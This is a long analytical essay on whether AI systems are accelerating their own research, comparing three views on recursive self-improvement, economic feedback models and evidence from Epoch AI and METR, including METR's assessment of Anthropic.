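People who hold this view still expect AI to progress rapidly. Naam estimates that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, yet he expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. He also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expected a year or more of rapid progress because coding assistants make the engineering of larger training runs manageable, but he thought that self-improvement would not lead to a fast takeoff.

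On the second premise, Smith describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more in research spending than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Rising cost is imperfect evidence for this, since competing companies may be paying more for the same researchers and chips. But it fits the record of other industries, and a strong loop should instead make progress cheaper as AI takes over more of the work.

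The third premise affects how to read almost every figure about AI's contribution. Suppose that finding an improvement takes 30 per cent more work each year, and that AI help raises each researcher's output by 30 per cent a year. Progress would continue at the same pace, even though AI did more of the research every year. A laboratory's accurate report that its models were contributing more than ever would therefore not show that research had sped up. Naam suspects that something like this is happening and that the industry may need better AI just to maintain its pace.

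Several people have argued for the fourth premise in different ways. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, looked at experiments with many agents working in parallel. Adding agents helps the group solve many problems faster, but it does much less to help the group solve harder problems, and that second gain may stop altogether. If this holds for research, a million copies of a competent AI researcher would work through a long list of routine ideas very quickly without finding the hard ones. Naam says there is less experimental data than he would like, and his results concern today's models.

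Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked at Epoch AI before founding the start-up Mechanize, argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that better algorithms have depended on growing amounts of computing power for experiments. They doubted that AI researchers confined to a data centre could make up for a lack of such growth. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, place more emphasis on real-world use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI has to learn many useful skills from such use, which organisations can only expand gradually when mistakes are costly or dangerous, as with self-driving cars.

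That argument is stronger for the wider economy than for AI research. A laboratory can test a new training method on its own chips without waiting for hospitals or car owners to adopt it. Some parts of the work do depend on other people, and Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. The article also warns against naming any task as safe from automation, since designing new algorithms seemed safe until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, started doing it.

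In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord also finds that growth towards infinity is harder to reach than recent models based on economics suggest.

Supporters of the first view have a good reply to the fifth premise. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly, the pace rises at most tenfold, and at 99 per cent it rises at most a hundredfold. The last few tasks that people hand over could matter more than all the earlier ones, and measurements made while humans still do essential parts of the work could understate how strong the loop later becomes. This reply fails if the remaining delay comes from experiments rather than people, because an AI that took over every human task would still have to wait for chips to run the experiments. So the second view depends more on its fourth premise than on any current estimate.

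### Language models are the wrong kind of system

The third view is about what kind of learning could lead to a better successor at all. It comes in two forms. In the strong form, recursive self-improvement requires a new architecture, meaning a different basic design for the system. In the weak form, a language model could take part in it, but only with a steady signal from outside to tell it when it is wrong. Both forms start from the same four premises:

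1. To improve itself, a system has to tell a better successor from one that is merely different.
2. A language model learns to reproduce the patterns in its training data, and this alone gives it no such test.
3. If the same model also writes the data and grades the results, its scores can rise because it agrees with itself more.
4. Real improvement therefore needs correction from outside the model, such as experiments, proof checkers or measured performance.
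5. In the strong form, using this correction well also takes a model of how the world works, which language models don't learn.
6. So language models can't drive recursive self-improvement without a steady outside signal (the weak form) or a new architecture (the strong form).

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, proposed an alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The system would learn to predict, in abstract terms, how its actions would change the world, and then search for actions that lead to its goal. LeCun doubts that a model trained to predict text will gain this ability just by being made larger, and in September 2026 he still thought that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus favours combining neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, because he thinks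 neural networks alone are unreliable on cases unlike their training data.

The abilities language models have gained since 2023 are evidence against the strong form, but not decisive evidence. A system could excel at tasks with checkable answers and still be unable to choose a good research direction. Favaro and Clark acknowledge this as one way progress might stall. Even if the strong form is correct, the loop is blocked only until someone finds the new architecture, which researchers may do sooner with AI help.

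Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue for the weak form. They deny that training a model to predict the next word amounts to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs that could have produced the data. Their main claim about self-improvement is that a model which only learns to match its own output has nothing to steer it toward improvement. If it matches perfectly, it doesn't change, and if it drifts, the change could be useful, neutral or harmful.

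Zenil and colleagues distinguish a system that works without people from one that works without outside evidence. They would have no objection in principle to an agent that read instruments, ran experiments and sent its ideas to independent checkers, even if it needed hardly any human labour. They also allow the share of outside data in each generation to shrink towards zero, provided that the total correction across generations grows without limit.

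They call the missing ingredient "symbolic model synthesis", which means building and testing explicit structures such as programs, equations or causal models. A neural network that does this would qualify, even without a separate symbolic part. They say that leading systems, including Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, have adopted such methods and are no longer purely statistical language models, though they remain limited. Marcus similarly counted OpenAI's o3 as partly symbolic in July 2025 because it could write and run code.

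These concessions bring the third view much closer to the other two. If a language model stops counting as one when it gets a code interpreter, the claim that language models can't drive recursive self-improvement has little relevance to today's laboratories, because their agents all have such tools. A coding agent gets outside correction when its program fails a test, as does a research team when its new training method produces a worse model. The weak form still applies where such checks are slow, expensive or missing, as when someone must decide which of several research programmes will produce useful results in two years.

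In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that recent gains in coding and mathematics came largely from reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks, so they don't imply that models are gaining the other skills that self-improvement needs. He also notes that a group of agents usually consists of copies of one model with the same training. The copies tend to converge on the same ideas, which he compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. A company could reduce this problem by mixing models or giving agents different information, so this is more a flaw in present methods than a permanent limit.

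### What the views share

All three views accept that AI already contributes to AI research. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. He says attempts to make models train and improve new systems have produced minor gains rather than creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks companies are now much closer to those leaps.

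The views also share more premises than their conclusions suggest. The scientists who warn of an explosion say that diminishing returns could prevent it. Naam allows for AI that does all the research, so he could accept the first four premises of the first view and still reject its conclusion. Zenil and colleagues argue that AI has made candidate ideas easy to produce, so the hard part is now finding out which ones work. Favaro and Clark report a similar surplus at Anthropic, where staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue. They also expect that if research were fully automated, the pace of progress would depend largely on how much computing power was available. Naam's position is similar, but he expects this limit to constrain progress much more.

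Most people who changed their minds late in 2026 moved towards the first view. In November METR published an assessment of Anthropic's research, guessing that AI had caused most of a recent acceleration there. According to Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the AI Futures Project and Patel shortened their forecasts, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, said that very rapid progress could come very soon. Patel's shift stands out because in 2025 he had argued that models' inability to learn on the job would delay transformative AI. Mowshowitz complains that many people were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying. If so, the number of people who changed their minds is a poor measure of how much new evidence there was.

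The laboratories also have money at stake. Favaro, Clark, Amodei and Pachocki work for companies that attract investors and customers by promising rapid progress. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, shortly before a share sale that Anthropic hoped would value it at $1.4 trillion. This is a good reason for outsiders to check the companies' internal figures, but it doesn't affect whether the reasoning from those figures is valid. Critics can have financial interests too. LeCun has founded a company to develop his alternative to language models.

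Smith doubts that the dispute matters as much as people in the industry think. In his introduction to Naam's first essay, he wrote that AI would look godlike by 2040 whether or not an intelligence explosion happens. He may be right about how capable AI will become, but the views imply very different amounts of time to prepare for it.

### The questions that divide them

The disagreement comes down to six questions that evidence can help to answer.

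1. How strong does the loop have to be to sustain itself? The answer depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and on how much a better model adds to research. Eth and Davidson think that the feedback could well be strong enough after full automation, while Naam thinks that it falls far short. Both have to rely on records from a time when humans did most of the research.

2. Has progress sped up, and is AI the reason? Naam sees no sign of runaway acceleration, whereas METR attributes most of a recent speed-up at one company to AI. Anyone who credits AI has to separate its effect from that of extra chips, staff and spending.

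3. How much does AI add to researchers' work? A researcher who writes code several times faster may still wait just as long for experiments to finish. Even Favaro and Clark say that the number of lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain at Anthropic. The useful quantity is how much sooner the next model arrives, or how much better it is, and nobody can observe that directly.

4. What can agents do alone? They are good at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified. People disagree about whether agents can choose a question worth asking, notice that an approach has failed and start again, and about whether more training of the present kind will teach them to.

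5. Can a system learn from its own output? It can in mathematics, where a company can have a model produce a large number of problems and solutions, keep only the ones that check out and train the next model on those. The holders of the third view doubt that this extends to work without a reliable check, and much of the judgement in research is work of that kind.

6. Will computing power or data hold the loop back? With a fixed number of chips, extra AI researchers may do little more than lengthen the queue for experiments, unless they find ways to learn more from each one. Data could be a separate limit, because language models need far more examples than people do to learn something new. Transformer suggests that closing this gap will probably take new paradigms. Holders of the first view expect automated researchers to find them.

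## How strong the feedback must be to sustain itself

AI progress speeds up without outside help only if the extra research done by better models outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Economists have a way to compare these two effects.

### The return to research

The simplest case is a company whose AI systems do all its research on a fixed stock of chips. If better algorithms let models run, as well as train, with less compute, then doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Its research effort therefore grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency.

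How much this helps depends on the return to research, r. This is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work so far, doubles. If r is 1, doubling the cumulative effort doubles efficiency. If r is 0.5, the company has to quadruple the cumulative effort to get the same result. The time that each doubling of efficiency takes then follows in three steps:

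1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before.
2. The company has twice as many AI researchers as it had for the previous doubling, so it supplies effort twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes four months, the next ones take:

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
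|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second | 5.4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Third | 7.2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 9.8 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Fifth | 13.1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 39.5 | 20 | 13.3 |

At r = 0.7, progress slows down even though AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers keeps doubling. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take about 19 months in total.

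The formula leaves out several factors that matter well before then. At r = 1.5, the seventh doubling takes one month and later ones take less. If each doubling requires a new model that takes at least a month to train and test, the acceleration stops there. Efficiency then doubles once a month, which is still a 4,096-fold gain each year. The formula also assumes that r stays constant and that adding AI researchers is equivalent to adding research effort. In practice, those researchers need chips for their experiments, and the stock of chips is fixed.

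The formula also omits gains in the researchers' ability, which makes it too pessimistic. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the researchers grow in number but remain equally able. A company could also use its research to make the AI models smarter, and would do so whenever that helped more than adding researchers. Ord therefore treats formulas like this one as something of a lower bound.

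### Why harder ideas don't settle the matter

Most models of the loop build on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers, A is algorithmic efficiency and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is higher when past discoveries make new ones harder to find. The return to research is λ divided by β.

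Suppose researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1) and ideas get harder to find at the same rate (β = 2/3) whether humans or AI do the research. With a fixed number of human researchers, the rate of improvement grows only as A^(1/3), so the percentage gain shrinks every year. If AI does the research and L grows in proportion to A, the rate grows as A^(4/3) and the percentage gain rises every year, as in the r = 1.5 column of the table.

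This distinction affects how to read the historical evidence. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three fellow economists, found that industries from farming to semiconductors need ever more research. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues note that two studies of software, Erdil et al. (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025), also find that improvements don't sustain faster progress through their direct effect on later research.

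These findings show that β is above zero, so progress would slow if the number of researchers stayed fixed. The fully automated company needs only a β smaller than λ. So Eth and Davidson could find diminishing returns in software and still conclude that automated research might overcome them. Chips and crops are weaker evidence because neither can do the research.

### A condition for partly automated research

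At today's companies, humans still do much of the research, and a doubling of efficiency doesn't double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

All three factors are elasticities, or percentage changes caused by a 1 per cent change in something else. Suppose a company's algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. This makes its models more capable, which adds to its research effort and eventually makes the algorithms more efficient again. If this further gain is more than 1 per cent, each improvement leads to a larger one and growth speeds up, but if it is less, the gains shrink each time. In the fully automated company, research effort rises by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency, so the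 condition reduces to r > 1.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related threshold in a different way. He adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology, which is the number of people each patient infects. His version compares how much a gain in AI ability raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. He counts only the part of the gain that survives the whole development process. For example, a model that writes excellent code contributes little if the code waits weeks for review or never reaches the next model.

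In Burtsev's basic model, extra chips and staff can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. So a company could be improving its models very quickly while the loop remains too weak to sustain itself. Conversely, a loop that has only just crossed the threshold produces an acceleration too small to notice. Even if METR's guess in November 2026 that AI caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic is correct, it does not establish that the loop is above the threshold.

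The length of a development cycle also limits how fast a self-sustaining loop can run. In the same model, each cycle multiplies a small gain by at most the reproduction number. If that number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gain grows at most 1.5-fold every six months, no matter how many researchers the company adds.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into their condition, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as the measure of AI ability.

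One estimate of the return to research divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It assumes that efficiency tripled each year and that staff and chips for experiments each roughly tripled as well, so the ratio is about 1.

To estimate how much AI ability rises with efficiency, they use the past relationship between ECI scores and training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. Each doubling adds about 4.5 ECI points, so one extra point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency on the model's logarithmic scale, or 17 per cent in ordinary terms.

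The paper has almost no evidence on how much AI ability raises research effort, so it calculates how large the effect would have to be. Since the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by at least the same 15 per cent. Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, made its research 15 per cent more productive.

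They then compare this threshold with the period since coding agents appeared. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent Claude Code, studies hadn't established that AI made engineers any faster. In an Anthropic survey published in April 2026, staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is about 9 per cent per point. Meeting the threshold throughout this period would have required research effort to rise roughly tenfold.

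At 9 per cent the three factors multiply to about 0.6, so a 10 per cent improvement in efficiency would eventually lead to another 5 or 6 per cent. That is too little for self-sustaining acceleration, but if 0.6 held for long enough, the feedback would more than double the growth that extra staff and chips produce alone. At 0.9 it would multiply that growth tenfold. AI could therefore speed up progress a great deal before the loop reaches the threshold.

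### How far to trust the comparison

In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution is justified because small changes to the inputs can reverse the result.

The 9 per cent figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It relies on employees' fourfold estimate of their own productivity gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. In METR's *Notes*, a series of unpolished research updates, Thomas Kwa argues, based on how much code Anthropic's staff produce, that coding agents plausibly more than double individual researchers' output. A twofold gain would reduce the figure to 4 per cent per point. The calculation also combines a survey from the launch of Claude Mythos Preview with the ECI score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

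Even a correct figure for people's productivity would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also takes chips. How much it overstates the gain depends on how easily labour can replace the chips used in experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this from the records of four leading laboratories, but the results are inconclusive.

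The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only pre-training and others cover the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, the return to research is between about 0.4 and 2.1. The threshold is then 42 per cent per ECI point at the lowest return and 7 per cent at the highest, which is below their 9 per cent estimate. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would lower the estimated return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

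The paper treats the response of AI ability to efficiency as the best measured of the three factors, but the estimate still depends on algorithms helping as much when compute is fixed as they did when it was growing. Gundlach and colleagues, whom the paper cites, find that past algorithmic progress mostly helped very large training runs. In the extreme case, new algorithms would be useless until the company had a bigger cluster. But companies may have found such algorithms because they were looking for methods to suit the bigger clusters they planned. With a fixed stock of chips, human or AI researchers would have reason to look for methods that work at the existing scale.

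The comparison also uses the average effect of an ECI point on research, and that effect has probably been rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was useful to researchers. Newer models can also do more parts of the job. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude's were better 50 per cent of the time for models released in 2025 and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview.

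If the effect of each extra point on research effort has been rising, the loop could already be strong enough to sustain itself even though the average effect is below the threshold. Suppose the effect was zero at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score and rose steadily over the next 16 points. An average of 9 per cent would then mean about 17 per cent for the latest point, which is above the threshold. This example accepts the doubtful fourfold figure, and nobody has measured the latest point separately. Still, we can't tell from the average whether the loop has recently crossed the threshold.

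Better data would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Laboratories could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) calls for similar experiments. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

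### Why Naam finds a larger gap

By the calibration above, the loop is about 1.7 times too weak. Naam links his own estimate to the same model, but says the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger. The model's second method of estimating how research effort responds to AI ability gives his range exactly if running AI agents takes about a tenth of research spending. The steps are:

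1. An extra ECI point is worth as much to a company as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues derive this from a 2023 study of how far extra computation at answering time can replace extra training.
2. If a company divides its budget efficiently, a 1 per cent increase in any input raises research effort by that input's share of spending. At a tenth of spending, 1 per cent more agents adds 0.1 per cent.
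3. An extra ECI point therefore adds 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort.
4. The threshold of 15 per cent is five to ten times as high.

The one-tenth share is an assumption, because no laboratory has published the figure. But the survey figures give a similar result after accounting for the cost of chips. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making staff four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per ECI point. Making them twice as productive raises it by about 1.4 per cent per point. Both results are again roughly five to ten times too small for the feedback to sustain itself.

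The two gaps differ mainly because the 9 per cent estimate treats a fourfold gain in people's productivity as a fourfold gain in all research effort. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in research is usually smaller than the gain in people's tasks. Naam's range is therefore probably a more accurate estimate than theirs of the loop's average strength since early 2025.

It is less useful for predicting when the loop might become strong enough. Much of the five- to tenfold gap comes from the small assumed share of spending on AI agents, which companies can change quickly, so the gap could close sooner than its size suggests. If the share rose from a tenth to a half, an extra ECI point would add as much as 15 per cent to research effort, which is the threshold. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows how fast such a share can rise, although it must have started very low.

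Calculations like this also assume that a smooth relationship in past data holds in conditions the data don't cover. Managers set budgets based on what they expect from AI at the time, so budgets can lag behind a tool that improves every few months. The 2023 study is old, and the 15 to 30 per cent figure combines estimates from different tasks and generations of models. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, called it cogent but said it necessarily rests on many assumptions, and he was agnostic about its conclusion.

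There is also evidence that spending more on agents will achieve less than the arithmetic implies. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train fastest. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but the gains had roughly levelled off once a run cost a few thousand dollars. Returns on human labour fell much more slowly. If agents behave the same way in a laboratory's main research, raising their share of the budget to half would waste much of the money.

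### Feedback from revenue and rivals

The discussion so far covers only better algorithms on a fixed supply of chips. More capable models also bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback through revenue adds to the software loop. If software contributes 0.6, feedback through revenue needs to contribute only another 0.4 for progress to accelerate.

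These loops are slower, because building data centres and power supplies takes longer than changing code. Their strength is also hard to estimate, because laboratories pay for most of their growth with investors' money, and their budgets therefore depend on what investors expect from AI as well as on what it currently earns. Unlike the software-only acceleration in *AI 2027*, self-sustaining acceleration of this kind would need a steadily growing supply of chips and electricity, and could stop if either ran short.

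Companies can also strengthen each other's loops through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. Suppose a gain at one company leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large in its own next models and one 0.4 times as large in a rival's. If the rival's gains have the same effects in return, neither company's loop can sustain itself alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Burtsev shows more generally that loops too weak to sustain themselves separately can do so together. A calculation for Anthropic alone could therefore find the loop too weak even when the industry's loop is strong enough.

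### Growth spurts

A feedback loop that passes the threshold may later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development more than others, which could cause temporary periods of faster growth.

Suppose that developing a model involves two kinds of computation that cost the same, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that part ten times cheaper, the total cost falls to 55 per cent of what it was and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. If AI makes it a thousand times cheaper, overall efficiency still doesn't quite double. Anyone who measured only that part would see explosive progress, but the overall gain would stall until AI could improve the other part too.

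Some improvements also have a hard limit. If the low-level code that carries out a model's calculations uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, even a perfect rewrite by AI could only double the speed. Other kinds of algorithmic improvement have already produced gains of several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. Since AI is likely to help first with easily checked work such as speeding up code, rapid early gains would be weak evidence of how long the acceleration could last.

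Burtsev models the same pattern for a whole research approach with a limited number of discoveries to make. In his example, each small step towards the limit lowers research productivity by a larger percentage than the one before. The percentage doubles by the halfway point and reaches ten times its starting value at 90 per cent of the way. The reproduction number falls as this percentage rises, so if AI's contribution stays the same, a loop that starts at 3 drops below 1 after two-thirds of the distance. A major scientific advance could move the limit and start another spurt.

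A temporary spurt could still matter a great deal. It might take AI from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it before progress slowed, leaving people who had counted on years to prepare with much less time.

### Accelerating research without broader ability

The loop requires AI to get better at AI research, but not at law, nursing or running a business. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that affect the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities appear in the condition for accelerating algorithmic progress.

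AI might improve faster at AI research than at many other jobs, partly because of the data available for training. Transformer notes that companies can generate data most easily for tasks that a computer can check. Much of AI research involves writing code that has to run and beat a score. Many other jobs have no such check, and models may need examples from real workplaces that better algorithms can't supply.

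Broad capabilities will accelerate as well only if the benefit they get from each improvement in algorithms doesn't shrink too fast. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles three times in one year, four times in the next and five times in the year after. If each doubling adds four points to a measure of broad ability in the first year, three in the second and 2.4 in the third, the measure rises by 12 points every year. AI research would be accelerating, but people outside the field would see steady progress.

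The separation might not last. A system that was good only at improving algorithms could discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while they work. Either discovery would remove much of the need for specialised data, and the acceleration could then spread quickly to other work. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term, but they don't rule out it spreading this way.

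The distinction also complicates their own calibration, because the ECI combines results from many kinds of test. If companies train their models mainly to do AI research, research ability could rise much faster than the overall score. Each ECI point would then add more to research effort than it did in the past.

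## Whether progress has sped up, and whether AI is the cause

If AI contributes much to AI research, models should be improving faster than they used to. There is evidence of two accelerations, probably with different causes. The first began across the industry in 2024, and anyone can check it in public data. The second began at Anthropic in late 2025, and most of the evidence for it is private.

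### The break in 2024

The most careful public test of the first acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Epoch used four measures of ability:

- the ECI
- METR's 50 per cent time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, so that a constant doubling time appears as a straight line
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

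For each measure, Epoch compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added the next observation and repeated both steps. Predicting new data is a harder test than fitting past data, because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data and still predict badly.

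On the first three measures, a single straight line from 2023 onwards predicted progress poorly. The best predictions across the three came from two lines, one for reasoning models such as o1 and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

This pattern looks more like the effect of a new training method than of a feedback loop. A loop strong enough to sustain itself would keep bending the curve upwards, while a new method could cause a break followed by a steeper line. But several of the bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not settle on one growth rate, and its data don't exclude a loop.

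The timing also fits the new method better than it fits AI-assisted research. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, when developers had little AI help beyond chatbots and code completion. Anthropic's coding agent came out five months later. An earlier Epoch analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the break in the ECI even earlier, in April 2024. After that, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, roughly 90 per cent faster than before, which implies a previous rate of about eight. Only a few models a year set a new record, so nobody can date the break to the month. A break before o1's release would be evidence against o1 as the whole explanation, but stronger evidence against AI-assisted research.

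WeirdML V2, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration. Models taking it get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks like that. If faster research had caused the break, some of the benefit should have appeared here too, because researchers who work faster can improve every part of training. If RL caused it, progress should have sped up most in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in those fields. However, Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a modest break.

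Epoch also warns that "reasoning" is a loose label. Within a few months, companies began to use more RL, let models write out their reasoning, and spend more computation on each answer. The test can't separate the effects of these changes, but none of them required AI to do AI research.

### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizons show a similar speed-up. METR originally found that they doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks to its test set and removed some flawed ones. With the revised tasks, the doubling time was 89 days measured from 2024, or 17-fold growth a year, and 131 days measured from 2023, or about sevenfold. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, gives a rate of about tenfold a year. All three rates are much higher than the original one, but the size of the speed-up depends heavily on the starting date.

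The post attributes the faster growth to RL and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. If a company raises RL from 1 to 50 per cent of its training compute, RL compute grows 50-fold without any increase in the total. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the total.

We can't tell from the time horizon whether that slowdown has come. METR has few long tasks, so its estimates for the best models are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a record 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in the original suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, but the upper end of the uncertainty range was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. The result also depends on the success rate used. At 80 per cent, the horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same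 as for older models.

In March 2026, METR also corrected its statistical method, which lowered recent results by up to 20 per cent. With a doubling time of 89 days, that equals at most about a month of progress. The lack of long tasks is a bigger problem, because METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in spring 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Time horizons are therefore good evidence that progress accelerated in 2024, but almost no evidence about whether it accelerated again in 2026.

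### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The main evidence for a second acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

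The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of short posts, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15.

METR's overall judgement is close to this measurement but less precise. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure what has happened to broader, vaguer work. Its staff disagreed about the evidence, but most of those on the project accepted the estimate.

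METR had not expected this result. It had reasoned that improvements get harder to find and depend on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's change of mind makes its conclusion more credible, since it was not trying to confirm what it already believed.

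### Why training compute is not the explanation

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was still growing and improving the models. But if it grew at the same rate as before, it would have added about the same number of points each year, so it can't explain why the yearly gain rose.

In the past, each doubling of compute has added about 4.5 ECI points. If Anthropic's compute grew fourfold a year before October 2025, that growth would have added nine points a year. To gain another 14 points a year through compute alone, Anthropic would have had to increase its compute more than thirtyfold a year. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many different areas and would probably have noticed a change that large.

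This argument doesn't rule out every kind of computing power, because METR's published statement is about training compute. A company can also make faster progress by running more experiments, giving each researcher more chips, or hiring more people. METR saw data on headcount and experiments too, but readers of the public version can't check how much those inputs changed.

### What the unreleased models add

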